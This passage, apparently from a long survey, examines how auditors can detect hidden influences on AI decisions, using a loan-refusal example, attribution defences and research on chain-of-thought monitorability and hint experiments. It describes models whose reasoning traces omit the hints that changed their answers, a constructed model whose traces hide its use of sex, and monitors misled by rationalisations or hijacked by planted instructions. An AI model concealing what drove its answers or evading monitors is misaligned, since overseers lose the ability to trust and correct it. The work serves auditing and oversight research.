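*Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?* (Goyal, Cen and Ho, 2026) measures how much auditors gain from seeing inside a model. In one task, a developer sometimes answered a query with the model's response to a different input, chosen to look plausible. Small neural networks served as detectors of these false answers and were scored by AUROC, the chance that a detector rates a random false answer as more suspicious than a random honest one. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing.

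When the detector saw only the model's yes-or-no prediction, its AUROC stayed at about 0.50, however many queries it learned from. Access to the raw score behind the prediction added 0.08 on average. The hidden layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and the one nearest the input 0.05. These gains come from 1,500 small classifiers with five features each, so we can't infer from them what an auditor would gain with a large model.

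The results differed when the task was to estimate the gap in average predictions between two groups. For all but the smallest estimating networks, more queries cut the average error by 0.04 to 0.10, while deeper access cut it by only 0.01 to 0.03. An auditor who trusts the bank's answers should therefore ask for more of them, but one who doesn't trust them needs internal access or an independent record of what the bank decided.

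Some auditors can't query the model. Rawal, Onitiu and colleagues (2026), in *Rule of Thumb*, point out that the EU's AI Act gives regulators access to test data and outputs, but doesn't always let them get outputs for new inputs. A common workaround is to train a copy of the model on recorded data and explain the copy. When Rawal and colleagues repeated an audit of Amazon's product rankings this way, SHAP ranked the features differently for two copies that were both 69% accurate.

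### Defences and their limits

One defence is to base attributions only on realistic inputs. Anders and colleagues keep only the part of the gradient that points in directions in which real data vary. In the two-feature example, sex and the customer code can only change together, so each gets an attribution of −5 whatever the value of λ, and the bank gains nothing by moving weight between them. But the auditor has to work out how real data vary, which took about 48 hours on four graphics processors for one set of small photographs. An attacker can also target the restricted attributions directly, though this was much less effective in Anders and colleagues' tests.

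Rule of Thumb, Rawal and colleagues' method, uses no artificial inputs. It learns to predict a model's recorded outputs from random subsets of the features, and scores each feature by how much knowing it changes the prediction. Two models with the same outputs on all the recorded data therefore get the same explanation. In each of ten repeats of the attack by Slack and colleagues, Rule of Thumb ranked the hidden feature first in more than 89% of explanations. SHAP and LIME did so in at most 5% of explanations in all but one case.

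The drawback is that both approaches, like the version of SHAP that conditions on revealed features, can assign sex a share of the attribution even when the model does not use it as an input. An auditor can treat that share as a reason to investigate, but not as proof that changing the applicant's sex would change the decision.

Smoothing is a defence against altered inputs. Dombrowski and colleagues replace the network's sharp bends with gentle curves when they calculate the explanation. If the output is the larger of x₁ and x₂, smoothing gives each feature about half the credit at both (1.01, 1) and (1, 1.01), so a tiny change in the input no longer reverses the explanation. Attackers who knew about the smoothing still had some success, but much less. The smoothed explanation is also less accurate about very small changes, since the real output at (1.01, 1) depends only on x₁. Smoothing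 does not prevent someone from moving weight between features in a linear model, which has no bends to smooth.

Direct queries avoid these problems if the answers come from the model that makes the real decisions. But software that can detect LIME's altered rows might also detect an auditor's test applications, so the test applications should look like ordinary ones, with related entries changed together. The bank can also limit how many queries it accepts.

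The auditor can then compare the answers with evidence the bank doesn't control, such as customers' own decision letters. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (2023) tests whether a firm's answers are consistent with a second source that may contain errors. On census data, the test had an 80% chance of detecting a firm that flipped answers at random but only a 57% chance of detecting one that shifted its scores, so a bank that passes such a test could still be giving false answers.

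## Applying the same argument to reasoning traces

Suppose the bank that refused the man used a language model and gave him its reasoning trace, which never mentions his sex. The attribution theorem as stated doesn't apply to reasoning traces, so we can't use it to conclude that the trace is no better than a guess.

| | SHAP or Integrated Gradients | Reasoning trace |
|---|---|---|
| Form | One number per feature | Text |
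| Complete | Yes | No, because there are no numbers to add up |
| Linear | Yes | No, because features have no scores of their own |
| Role in the output | None, since it is calculated separately | The model reads it while computing the answer |
| Repeated runs | An exact calculation gives the same numbers | The text usually changes |

Without completeness and linearity, the construction that Bilodeau and colleagues use in their proof isn't available.

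Traces also differ in that they help produce the answer, which counts in their favour. Hao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reasoning Traces Shape Outputs but Models Won't Say So*, inserted artificial snippets of reasoning into the traces of three models. Across 45,000 samples, the insertions reliably changed the answers. A trace therefore contains at least some of what led to the answer, though not necessarily all of it.

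One step of the proof does apply to reasoning traces. If an observer has the same evidence about two models, it has to judge them the same way, even if the correct verdicts are opposite. Traces vary from run to run, so this step has to be restated in terms of probabilities.

### A bound for any kind of evidence

Let P₀ be the distribution of the evidence if the model ignores the applicant's sex, and P₁ its distribution if the model uses it. The evidence could be an attribution, one trace, a hundred traces or anything else. The total variation distance between P₀ and P₁ is the largest difference between the probabilities they give to the same set of outcomes R:

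TV(P₀, P₁) = max |P₁(R) − P₀(R)|, taken over all sets R.

The distance is 0 if the two distributions are identical and 1 if they never produce the same evidence. For every test,

sensitivity + specificity ≤ 1 + TV(P₀, P₁).

To prove this, let R be the set of evidence that the test flags. The sensitivity is P₁(R) and the specificity is 1 − P₀(R), so they sum to 1 + P₁(R) − P₀(R). By definition, P₁(R) − P₀(R) is at most the distance. A test that makes some of its decisions at random is an average of tests that don't, so the same bound applies to it.

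The lecture notes *High-Dimensional Statistics* (2023) derive this standard result from the Neyman–Pearson lemma. By the same lemma, the best test flags any evidence more probable under P₁ than under P₀, and this test reaches the bound.

The attribution theorem is the case where the distance is zero. Exact attributions are deterministic, and the two models in the proof have identical ones, so sensitivity and specificity sum to at most 1. In the earlier example with two scoring models, using an approved woman as the reference made the attributions differ, which raised the distance from 0 to 1 and made a perfect test possible.

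Usually many models would count as "using sex", and many others as "ignoring" it. In the worst case, the sum can't exceed 1 plus the smallest distance between any model of one kind and any model of the other, so the limit falls to 1 if even one such pair has identical evidence.

Applying this bound to traces is an inference from a standard statistical result, not a published theorem. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that the problematic pairs exist for attributions, but for traces someone has to show that such a pair is possible or estimate the distance for the models in question.

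*Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* (2023) already bounds what a reader can infer from text in this way. It proves that no detector of machine-written text can have an AUROC above 1/2 + TV − TV²/2, where TV is the total variation distance between machine and human text. When TV is 0.02, the limit is about 0.52, barely above the 0.5 expected from guessing.

### One trace or a hundred

A cue is a part of the prompt that might sway the answer, such as the line that gives the applicant's sex. Suppose a model that uses the cue mentions it in 2% of its traces, while models that ignore it never do. Suppose the remaining traces look the same whichever model wrote them. The distance for a single trace is then 0.02.

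The best test flags a model if at least one trace mentions the cue. It never flags a model that ignores the cue, so its specificity is 100%. Its sensitivity with n independent traces is 1 − 0.98ⁿ.

| Traces read | Sensitivity of the best test | Sensitivity + specificity |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2% | 1.02 |
| 10 | 18% | 1.18 |
| 50 | 64% | 1.64 |
| 100 | 87% | 1.87 |
| 200 | 98% | 1.98 |

The man has learned almost nothing from one trace that doesn't mention his sex. If the 2% figure is right, an auditor with 100 traces that don't mention sex has good evidence that the model doesn't use it.

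Researchers studying the detection of machine-written text had a similar disagreement. *On the Possibilities of AI-Generated Text Detection* (2023) argues that the limit on detectors is too pessimistic in practice, because an investigator can often collect many texts from one account. If the texts are independent, the distance approaches 1 exponentially fast as their number grows. *Can AI-Generated Text be Reliably Detected?* suggests that a plagiarism detector should catch more than 90% of machine texts and falsely accuse fewer than 1% of human authors. To meet that standard, the auditor in the example would need 114 traces.

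These figures depend on the traces being independent. Suppose sex comes up in every trace for 2% of applicants and in none for the rest. If the man isn't among the 2%, running his application 100 times is no better than running it once. The auditor would have to read traces for 100 different applicants.

False alarms matter even more. Some models might mention an applicant's sex when summarising the form but not use it in the decision. If models that ignore the cue mention it in 1% of traces, the best test with 100 traces flags any model that mentions it at least twice. This test catches 60% of the models that use the cue but also flags 26% of those that don't, so the sum falls from 1.87 to 1.33.

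### How a model can use a cue without any sign in the trace

If a model uses the cue but never mentions it, and its traces are distributed exactly like those of a model that ignores the cue, the distance between the two distributions is zero. It stays zero however many traces the auditor reads.

Such a model is possible because its answer can depend directly on the prompt. Language-model versions of the earlier models A and B illustrate this. Both write their traces from the applicant's finances alone. For finances like the man's, 90% of traces are unfavourable and 10% are borderline. The models then decide as follows.

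| Trace | Model A, man | Model A, woman | Model B, man | Model B, woman |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unfavourable (90% of runs) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse |
| Borderline (10% of runs) | Refuse | Refuse | Refuse | Approve |

Model B uses the line giving the applicant's sex only after it has finished the trace. Its traces are the same as model A's for both men and women, so nobody can use traces to distinguish the two models. The answers for the man don't help either, because both models always refuse him.

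This couldn't happen if the sex line affected the answer only through the trace. Model B approves women 10 percentage points more often than men with the same finances, so the distributions of traces for the two forms would have to be at least 0.10 apart in total variation distance, because turning traces into answers can't increase that distance. This minimum doesn't apply when the prompt can also affect the answer directly.

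The example shows that such a model can exist, but not that any bank uses one. Sathyanarayanan, Nagarsekar and Rathore (2026), in *Bypassing the Rationale*, looked for signs of a direct route in small language models. They replaced a model's internal states at the trace positions with states from a run without a trace, and measured how far the probability of a reference answer fell. They then did the same at random positions outside the trace. Their score ranges from 0 to 1 and is high when the answer depends much more on the trace positions than on the others.

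The models' average scores ranged from 0 for Qwen3-4B to 0.12 for Phi-mini-MoE-instruct. The average was close to 0 in almost every case on questions about common misconceptions, and tended to be higher on arithmetic problems that took many steps.

These low scores are compatible with answers that bypass the trace, but they don't establish that the answers do. As Sathyanarayanan and colleagues point out, a model can copy information from the trace to other positions in an early layer. Replacing the trace positions in a later layer then has no effect, even though the trace influenced the answer.

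### Silent traces that still carry the influence

A cue can also influence a trace that never mentions it. The earlier pair of traces, which weighed the same debt ratio differently without citing religion, may be an example. If a model regularly writes harsher traces for one group, its traces differ between the groups even though they never mention the cue.

*Untangling the Mechanisms of Misleading Context in Medical Question Answering* (2026) describes a way to test for this. It uses 40 traces in which a 14-billion-parameter reasoning model gave the answer favoured by a misleading cue without mentioning the cue. The test cuts each trace at various points, places the opening part after the same question without the cue, and generates the answer 30 times. Because the cue is no longer in the prompt, any shift towards its answer must come from the text of the trace. The bank could run the same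 test by placing the start of the man's trace after an otherwise identical form for a woman, then checking whether refusals become more common.

A reader needs traces from both forms to use such differences, because a harsh trace for the man might come from a model that is harsh with everyone.

An auditor who can run both forms may not need the traces. Model A never approves a woman with the man's finances, while model B approves her in 10% of runs. If the bank uses model B, 29 runs on the woman's form have a 95% chance of producing at least one approval. The zero-distance result doesn't rule out this test, because it applies to the traces and not to the model's answers on the woman's form.

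### How much a trace can add to the prompt

Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026), in *Analyzing and Improving Chain-of-Thought Monitorability Through Information Theory*, prove theorems about traces themselves, for a narrower kind of question. Their paper appeared in February 2026, and they revised it in October. They use four variables:

- X, the prompt
- Z, the trace, which the model writes after reading X
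- O, the output, which depends on both X and Z
- Y, the property the monitor wants to predict, which depends only on X and O

For example, Y might be whether a program hard-codes the expected test answers instead of solving the problem. The monitor reads the prompt and the trace but not the program.

The uplift, δ, is the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees X and Z, minus the accuracy of the best possible monitor that sees only X. Anwar and colleagues prove that

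0 ≤ δ ≤ √(2·I(Y; Z | X)).

Here I(Y; Z | X) is the conditional mutual information in nats (one nat is about 1.44 bits). It measures how much the trace reduces uncertainty about Y for someone who already knows the prompt. If the trace provides 0.005 nats, the uplift is at most √0.01 = 0.1, or 10 percentage points.

The proof compares the probabilities of each value of Y with and without the trace. The gain in accuracy can't exceed the sum of the absolute differences between these probabilities. By Pinsker's inequality, this sum is at most √(2D), where D is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, another measure of the difference between the two sets of probabilities. The average of D over prompts and traces is the mutual information. The bound follows because the average of a square root is never more than the square root of the average.

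The bound can be halved, because the gain can't exceed the total variation distance, which is half of that sum. So δ is at most √(I(Y; Z | X)/2), and with 0.005 nats the limit is 5 points instead of 10. This bound can't be tightened much further. If the prompt leaves Y at 50–50 and each trace shifts the odds to 55–45 in one direction or the other, accuracy rises by 5 points and the trace provides almost exactly 0.005 nats.

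High accuracy takes much more information. For a yes-or-no property that the prompt leaves at 50–50, Anwar and colleagues calculate the minimum that the trace must provide:

| Accuracy required | Minimum information from the trace |
|---|---|
| 70% | 0.119 bits |
| 90% | 0.531 bits |
| 99% | 0.919 bits |

### When zero uplift is misleading

Uplift can be zero even when the traces provide a useful test, because it measures accuracy, which also favoured the auditor who flagged no models. Suppose 10 of 1,000 programs cheat on their tests. The traces of 20 programs contain a suspicious phrase, and 8 of those programs cheat. A monitor that flags all 20 makes 14 mistakes, while one that flags nothing makes only 10. If the traces contain no other clues, the most accurate monitor flags nothing, and the uplift is zero. But checking for the phrase has a sensitivity of 80% and a specificity of almost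 99%, so a company that wants to catch cheating should do it.

The comparison also assumes that the prompt-only monitor knows how this model behaves on every prompt. Suppose a model always cheats on a certain task and describes the cheating in every trace. The uplift is again zero, because the prompt-only monitor already knows that the model will cheat. But an auditor who has never seen the model would learn about the cheating from the first trace.

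The total variation bound suits this auditor better because it compares what different models would write. Uplift suits a developer who knows the model well and wants to predict its behavior on a particular run.

### Information about the wrong part of the output

For a trace to provide any uplift, it must contain information about the output. This follows from an identity in the paper:

I(O; Z | X) = I(Y; Z | X) + I(O; Z | X, Y).

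The left side is the trace's information about the whole output. The first term on the right is its information about the property, and the second is its information about the rest of the output. No term can be negative, so if the trace provides no information about the output, it provides none about the property.

It isn't enough for the trace to carry information about the output, because all of that information could be in the last term. Suppose the bank's model writes letters with two parts, (A, B), where A is the decision and B is whether the letter asks for a guarantor. Given the prompt, A and B are independent, and each is equally likely to go either way. The trace reveals A but gives no information about B. It therefore provides one bit about the output, and a monitor can use it to predict the decision perfectly. But a monitor that has to predict whether the letter asks for a guarantor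 will be right only half the time, the same as without the trace.

Anwar and colleagues give a realistic programming example in which a trace fully describes a correct recursive algorithm, but the program crashes because of a choice the model makes only when writing the code, such as copying a large matrix at every step. They expect traces to be more useful for predicting broad features of a plan than for predicting such details.

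A later paper, *Monitorability Is Trainable* (Anwar, Bakker and colleagues, 2026), explains why the two kinds of information can differ. Training shapes a trace to help the model produce an output that earns a high reward. A monitor uses the trace for a different task, and training does not specifically reward preserving the information that task requires.

Therefore, even if a model needs its trace to solve a problem, the trace may not help answer a given monitoring question. A trace the model needs must contain information about the output, but so must a trace into which the model copied part of the output, or one in which it justified an answer it had already reached.

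### Two sources of error in real monitors

The results so far concern the best possible monitor. An earlier workshop paper, *Information-Theoretic Conditions for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability and Methods for Improving It*, explicitly states that a monitor must also be able to extract the information in the trace.

Anwar and colleagues treat a real monitor as doing two jobs. It predicts which outputs are likely to follow the trace, then judges whether those outputs have the property. Each job has its own error:

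- The information gap is the difference between the outputs that the monitor expects after a trace and those that the model would actually produce.
- The elicitation error is the difference between the monitor's judgement of an output and the correct judgement.

If the two errors add up to ε nats, the real monitor's accuracy is at most √(2ε) below that of the best possible monitor. For example, if the total error is 0.02 nats, the gap is at most 20 percentage points.

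The monitor described earlier, who couldn't read a French trace, has an information gap, which examples of the model's traces and outputs can narrow. The jury graded security analyses poorly even when it had the answers, which is closer to elicitation error. A more capable judge or more time to think can reduce that kind of error.

Anwar and colleagues expect elicitation error to be the larger problem for current models, because these models have limited ability to hide reasoning in coded text. They cite cases where misleading rationalisations distracted monitors or instructions planted in the text hijacked them.

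If a model does write in code, using the same model to predict its outputs removes the information gap. An auditor could give the bank's model the man's form and trace, have it continue from there 100 times, and have a separate judge examine the results. This differs from asking the model to explain itself. When Hao and colleagues asked models why their answers had changed, the models failed to disclose the most extreme inserted hints more than 90% of the time.

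The theory also implies that an ideal monitor with access to the output gains nothing from the trace, since Y depends only on the prompt and the output. Real monitors may still do better with the trace, because it can state something that is hard to work out from the output. For example, a reader may need hours to find the flaw in a long program, but only seconds to read in the trace that the model planned to skip a check.

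A monitor with limited computing power can fail even when the text it reads contains the information it needs. *On the Impossibility of Separating Intelligence from Judgment* (Ball, Gluch and colleagues, 2025) proves under cryptographic assumptions that, for some models and settings, no efficient external filter can reliably separate harmful prompts or outputs from harmless ones.

### Questions about why the model gave its answer

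Most of this theory doesn't cover the man's question. He wants to know whether his sex contributed to a decision he already knows, so he has no need to predict it. The prompt and the output don't determine the answer.

Model B refuses the man on every run, but for different reasons depending on the trace. It would also have refused a woman if the trace was unfavourable, but would have approved her if it was borderline. The answer to the man's question can therefore differ between runs with the same prompt and output.

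The requirement that a trace contain information about the output therefore doesn't apply to such questions. Model B's output for the man never varies, so the trace contains no information about it. But someone who knows how model B works can tell for certain from the trace whether the man's sex mattered on that run. The limit on uplift still holds if Y is the answer to a "why" question, because its proof doesn't assume that Y depends only on the prompt and the output.

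Anwar and colleagues acknowledge it is unclear whether their causal model applies to properties of the computation or of the AI model itself, such as whether the AI model is aware of its situation. *Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* (2026) treats monitoring influences and monitoring processes as distinct types of monitorability, each needing its own evidence.

The total variation bound covers the man's question because the two hypotheses can be about anything. He doesn't know whether the bank uses model A or model B, and both would refuse him every time and produce the same traces. He would learn more from a few dozen runs on a woman's form than from any number of traces on his own form.

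## Testing whether a trace reports what influenced the answer

By running its model on a woman's form, the bank can find out whether sex affects the decision. To find out whether the traces report this effect, it also has to count how often they give sex as a reason. The experiment has four steps:

1. Write two prompts that differ only in the cue.
2. Sample many traces and answers from each prompt.
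3. Compare how often each prompt leads to the answer the cue favours.
4. Among the runs with the cue that end in that answer, count the traces that cite the cue as a reason.

Suppose the cue is the line that says the applicant is a man, and the answer it favours is a refusal. In 100 runs on the man's form, the model refuses 60 times, and 6 of those 60 traces cite his sex. In 100 runs on the same form with only the sex changed, it refuses 20 times.

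### The excess fraction

The model also refuses a woman with the same finances in 20 of 100 runs, so some of the man's 60 refusals had nothing to do with sex. But the two forms differ only in sex, so sex explains at least 40 of his refusals.

*Chain of Thought Monitoring Can Fail Even When CoT Is Necessary* turns this reasoning into a formula. Let p₁₁ be the rate of the favoured answer with the cue and p₀₁ the rate without it. (The second subscript means that the model wrote a trace.) If p₁₁ is the larger, then

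R = (p₁₁ − p₀₁) / p₁₁

is a lower bound on the share of favoured answers that the cue influenced. Epidemiologists call this the excess fraction. In the example it is (0.6 − 0.2)/0.6 = 0.67.

If traces reported the influence whenever it occurred, at least 67% of the traces for these refusals would cite sex. Only 10% do, which is 15% of that minimum (0.10/0.67). At least 40 of the refusals depended on sex, and at most 6 of their traces cite it, so the traces report the influence in at most 15% of the cases where it occurred.

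*CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* (2026) uses subtraction instead. In 54 of the 100 runs, the model refused the man without citing his sex. Subtracting the 20 refusals expected without the cue leaves 34, so his sex influenced at least 34 runs whose traces don't cite it.

A ratio of 1 doesn't prove that reporting is good, because R can be much lower than the share of answers that were influenced. Suppose a model always relies on a certain laboratory value when it diagnoses a patient, and is always right. Without that value, it reaches the same diagnosis half the time from other evidence. R is then 0.5, although the value influenced every diagnosis. Traces that cite the value half the time would meet the minimum and still omit it in the other half of cases. R also measures only the net effect. If a cue pushes 30 runs in 100 towards refusal and another 30 away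 from it, R is 0, although the cue influenced 60 runs.

Small effects make the minimum very easy to meet. The largest gender effect that Arcuschin and colleagues found in loan decisions was 2.8 percentage points. If the model approved 50% of women and 47.2% of men, R for women's approvals would be 0.056, and the traces for those approvals would pass if 6% of them cited gender. The Fraunhofer-led team behind the formula excludes estimated effects of 8 points or less, partly because such a cue may only tip close calls and not be a key factor in the reasoning. This exclusion is sensible for judging reasoning in general, but a refused applicant may care a great deal about what tipped a close call.

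The cutoff is also needed because dividing by a small and uncertain difference gives unstable results. The team samples 1,000 traces per condition to decide which cues have a large enough effect, then scores those cues on fresh traces. Using the same traces for both steps would bias the score, because some effects pass the cutoff by luck.

### Why the test can't label a single answer

The man wants to know whether his own refusal was one of the 40 that depended on sex, but he can't find out from the counts. Rerunning his application as a woman's and getting an approval wouldn't show that it was, because a model that ignores sex and refuses 60% of the time would still approve 40% of refused applicants on a rerun.

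Removing the randomness doesn't solve this. Even if the model always picks the most probable token, changing one word of the prompt slightly changes the probabilities. At some point this may make a different token the most probable and change the rest of the text, even if the changed word had no bearing on the decision. With random sampling, two runs can produce identical traces on the man's form and different decisions on the woman's. The flip test would then label one trace as influenced by sex and the other as not influenced.

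It is just as hard to find answers that the cue definitely did not influence:

- Any refusal on the man's form might have depended on his sex.
- An approval might have too, if the cue sometimes works in the other direction. With several possible answers, a cue can also push the model towards one that the experimenter wasn't watching.
- Runs without the cue are free of its influence, but a monitor could pass all of them just by checking whether the trace repeats the cue.

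The excess fraction therefore gives a minimum for how often traces should cite a cue. It does not measure specificity, because a model that listed every entry on the form as a reason for every decision would get a perfect score.

### Hint experiments from 2023 to 2026

Most published experiments use exam questions, with a hint towards one option as the cue. The method goes back to Turpin and colleagues (2023). *Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes how Turpin's team ordered the multiple-choice options so that the correct one was always in the same position, such as B. GPT-3.5 and Claude 1.0 often followed the pattern when it pointed to a wrong answer, and accuracy fell by as much as 36%. The traces gave reasons for the wrong answers without mentioning the pattern.

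In April 2025, Anthropic published a similar study of reasoning models, which are trained to write long traces. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) describes it as the most comprehensive evaluation up to then. The study used six kinds of hint, including a user's suggested answer, a visual pattern and metadata. When a hint had changed the answer, Claude 3.7 Sonnet's trace acknowledged it 25% of the time and DeepSeek-R1's 39% of the time. Traces that left the hint out tended to be longer than those that acknowledged it, so length is not evidence that a trace reports what influenced the answer.

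Young repeated the test on 12 open-weight models with 498 questions. Acknowledgement of the hint ranged from 39.7% for Seed-1.6-Flash to 89.9% for DeepSeek-V3.2-Speciale. The total of 41,832 runs implies that each model answered each question once without a hint and once with each of the six hints. With only one run per condition, some answers probably changed by chance. Their traces had no influence from the hint to acknowledge, so counting them would make the rates too low.

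A keyword search found acknowledgements in about 87.5% of the traces but only 28.6% of the final answers. A customer who sees only the final answer would miss most of them.

*CRoS* (2026) shows how the choice of questions can reduce the problem of chance. It uses hints towards wrong answers, on open-ended questions that the model gets right without the hint. The model is then unlikely to reach the hinted answer by itself, so p₀₁ is close to 0 and R is close to 1. The share of traces that acknowledge the hint is therefore close to the share of influenced answers whose traces mention it.

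Newer models still make these omissions. In October 2026, *CoTs remain monitorable when being unfaithful requires computation* reported tests of eleven models, including Claude Opus 4.8. All of them chose the hinted answer more often when given a simple hint, and they often didn't disclose the hint.

Two other studies are closer to the bank's situation. A bank's model might look up the applicant's details in a database instead of finding them in the prompt. In *Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness of Reasoning Models Varies with Where and How Preference Cues*, Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) gave 15 open-weight models cues about a user's preferences, such as political views. The cues were either in the user's message or in a software tool's output. Some stated the preference outright, while others left the model to infer it from raw material such as emails.

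In all 15 models, traces were less likely to record a decision to follow the preference when the cue came from a tool rather than the user's message, and when it was implicit rather than explicit. The share of responses that followed the preference without recording the decision was 3 to 21 percentage points higher for tool cues. Telling the models to attribute every relevant piece of information to its source narrowed this gap in seven models and widened it in four. In some of the seven, the gap narrowed mainly because more responses followed cues in the user's message without recording the decision.

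Duzan and Stickland (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Monitoring Can Be Unreliable in Implicit-Influence Settings*, added casual remarks to everyday choices, such as a comment on an airline's labour practices in a question about flights. They gave a monitor the traces from seven reasoning models and told it which remark to look for. The monitor detected the remark's influence in only 16% of the cases where it had changed the model's choice. Adding the kind of instructions a developer might use to reduce bias lowered detection to 5%, although the remarks still changed the choices. Similarly, if a bank tells its model to consider only an applicant's finances, the traces could stop mentioning the applicant's sex even though it still affects the decisions.

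Detection was much better when the models were choosing software libraries for a programming task. Because results vary this much, the bank can't apply a rate from a published study to its own model.

The rates also depend on what counts as citing the cue. Models often restate every fact in the prompt before reasoning, so the excess-fraction test counts a trace as citing the cue only if its reasoning uses the cue. Gema and colleagues require the trace to state an intention to tailor the answer. When they replaced their judge, Claude Haiku 4.5, with GPT-5.6-Luna, the rate rose for every model, but the main patterns stayed the same. Young found that three ways of classifying the same 10,276 cases gave rates that differed by up to 12.9 percentage points.

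### What an omitted hint implies

Researchers disagree about whether a trace that leaves out a hint is unfaithful. Barez and colleagues, who first circulated their paper in 2025 and revised it in November 2026, list four conditions that a trace must meet to be a faithful explanation:

- **Causal relevance:** the steps matter to the answer, so replacing one with its opposite should make a difference.
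- **Causal dependence:** the conclusion depends on the written reasoning, and the reasoning isn't a justification for a conclusion reached some other way.
- **Completeness:** the trace discloses every causally important factor.
- **Soundness:** the reasoning follows appropriate standards, such as logic or law.

The last condition, soundness, doesn't belong on the list. The trace "He is a man, so refuse" could be an exact report of an indefensible decision. Barez and colleagues say that soundness isn't strictly required, because a model can reason badly, but they then call the four conditions jointly necessary.

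They argue that traces often fail these conditions, and that some failures are more serious than others. A trace that rationalises a hinted answer is actively misleading. A trace can also contain an error that the model corrects without saying so. For example, the model might calculate a triangle's longest side as 16 and then use the right value, 13. Such a trace is partially useful because the answer is right, even though the written reasoning is wrong. They describe a trace that leaves out a shortcut the model took as "lossy, not false".

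The shortcut example is weaker evidence than the others because it involves an explanation given after the answer, not a trace written while reaching it. Claude 3.5 Haiku added 36 and 59 partly by using something like a lookup table, but when asked how it got the answer, it described carrying digits.

Zaman and Srivastava replied in December 2025 with *Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* They argue that any short text must omit some of what happened inside the model, so a trace that leaves out a hint may be incomplete but not unfaithful. They first reproduced the usual result with three small models and three kinds of hint, finding that at least 80% of the traces behind hinted answers didn't acknowledge the hint. They then ran other tests on those traces.

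One test replaces the whole trace with an ellipsis. If the answer changes, the trace contributed to it. The answer changed for more than 20% of traces in many settings, and for up to 72% in later tests on larger models. Another test makes the model unlearn one step of the trace at a time and checks whether its answer changes. For Llama-3.2-3B, at least half of the testable traces contained a step that changed the answer when the model unlearned it.

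These results are evidence that the traces contribute to the answers. But a trace can contribute to an answer without mentioning the hint, so the results don't show that omitting the hint is harmless.

Zaman and Srivastava also sampled many traces for each question and measured the chance that at least one in k would acknowledge the hint. When the hint was a Stanford professor's opinion, this chance reached almost 90% for gemma-3-4b with 16 traces but stayed below 50% for the two other small models. When the hint was in metadata or marked with black squares, more samples made little difference. They take the increase with more samples as evidence that compression causes the omissions, and argue that faithfulness occurring at random would not produce it.

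That argument is mistaken, because the chance of at least one acknowledgement can't fall as k grows. If each trace independently acknowledged the hint 13% of the time, the chance with 16 traces would be 1 − 0.87¹⁶, or about 89%. The result helps an auditor who can collect 16 traces, but someone with a single trace would usually see no acknowledgement of the hint.

Their most informative test is causal mediation analysis, which separates the part of a hint's effect that passes through the trace from the part that bypasses it. The bank could do the same by combining each form with traces written for the other:

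| Form | Trace written for | Refusals |
|---|---|---|
| Woman's | Woman | 20% |
| Man's | Woman | 35% |
| Woman's | Man | 45% |
| Man's | Man | 60% |

Changing only the form raises refusals by 15 points, which is the direct effect of sex. Changing only the trace raises them by 25 points, which is the indirect effect. In Zaman and Srivastava's experiments, the professor hint had an indirect effect in all three small models through traces that never acknowledged it. The direct effect was generally larger for metadata hints, while the indirect effect was generally larger for black squares.

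(Their judge was poor at identifying acknowledgements. Only 36% of the traces it flagged really acknowledged the hint, and it found only 31% of those that did. They repeated the ellipsis and unlearning tests on traces without any of the hint's words, and the conclusions held.)

In *Local Causal Attribution of Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Wei, Belkhiter and colleagues (2026) take a single trace, remove one step or one piece of the prompt at a time, and measure how the probability of the later text changes. If the bank removed the line giving the man's sex this way, it would miss any of the line's influence that the rest of his trace already carried.

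In their revised paper, Barez and colleagues accept that hint tests can overstate unfaithfulness but consider any notable amount of it dangerous. Their view is closer to Zaman and Srivastava's than the papers' titles suggest. Barez and colleagues expect a trace to describe only the important factors, not every computation, and Zaman and Srivastava don't claim that all traces are faithful. But a hint that changes the answer is surely an important factor, so a trace that omits it doesn't fully report what produced the answer, though the reasons it does give may still have influenced the answer.

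Mediation tests could therefore support the claim that the reasoning in the trace about the man's debts contributed to the refusal, but they would not justify concluding that his sex made no difference just because the trace doesn't mention it.

### Following information through the trace

Hint experiments need someone to choose a hint. Jia, Benton and Easley (2026), in *Faithfulness as Information Flow*, look for measures that work without one. They ask whether the information that determines the answer passes from the prompt through the trace, or takes a shortcut around it. For a prompt P, trace C and answer A, they define three properties:

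- **Sufficiency:** the trace leaves little uncertainty about the answer, so the entropy H(A | C) is low.
- **Completeness:** once the trace is known, the prompt says almost nothing more about the answer, so the mutual information I(P; A | C) is close to 0.
- **Necessity:** changing the trace changes the answer.

Completeness in this sense is about information, whereas Barez and colleagues use the word for disclosing the important factors. Four ways in which the bank's model might work show how the properties combine:

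| How the model decides | Sufficient | Complete | Necessary |
|---|---|---|---|
| It decides from the form, and the trace ends with that decision | Yes | Yes | No |
| It writes a risk rating, then approves at random with a chance set by the rating | No | Yes | Yes |
| It writes a trace about finances, then uses sex to settle borderline cases | No | No | Yes |
| It writes harsher traces for men without mentioning sex, then follows the trace | Yes | Yes | Yes |

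Perfect sufficiency guarantees completeness, because I(P; A | C) can never exceed H(A | C). If the trace fully determines the answer, the prompt gives no further information about it. The three properties are therefore not quite logically independent, although Jia and colleagues say they are. Necessity does have to be tested separately, by intervening on the trace.

The last row matters most for the man. All the information passes through the trace, so the model has all three properties, but a reader would never learn that it treats men more harshly. These measures can detect information that bypasses the trace, but not whether the trace names the cue.

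Jia and colleagues estimate sufficiency by measuring how uncertain a separate model is about the answer after reading the trace. They estimate the other two properties either by blocking the original model's access to the prompt or the trace when it produces the answer, or by calculating how sensitive the answer is to small changes in each. The sensitivity calculation uses gradients, so it may not predict the effect of a large change.

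A check of the measures compared two models on questions where a hint had changed the answer. Judges found that Qwen3-8B acknowledged the hint in 89.4% of cases and DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B in 54.3%. The sufficiency and gradient measures also ranked Qwen3-8B as more faithful, but a necessity measure based on blocking access to the trace ranked DeepSeek-R1-Distill-14B higher. With only two models, a measure unrelated to faithfulness would have a one-in-two chance of getting the order right, so this is weak evidence even for the measures that passed.

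### Predicting the answer to an altered input

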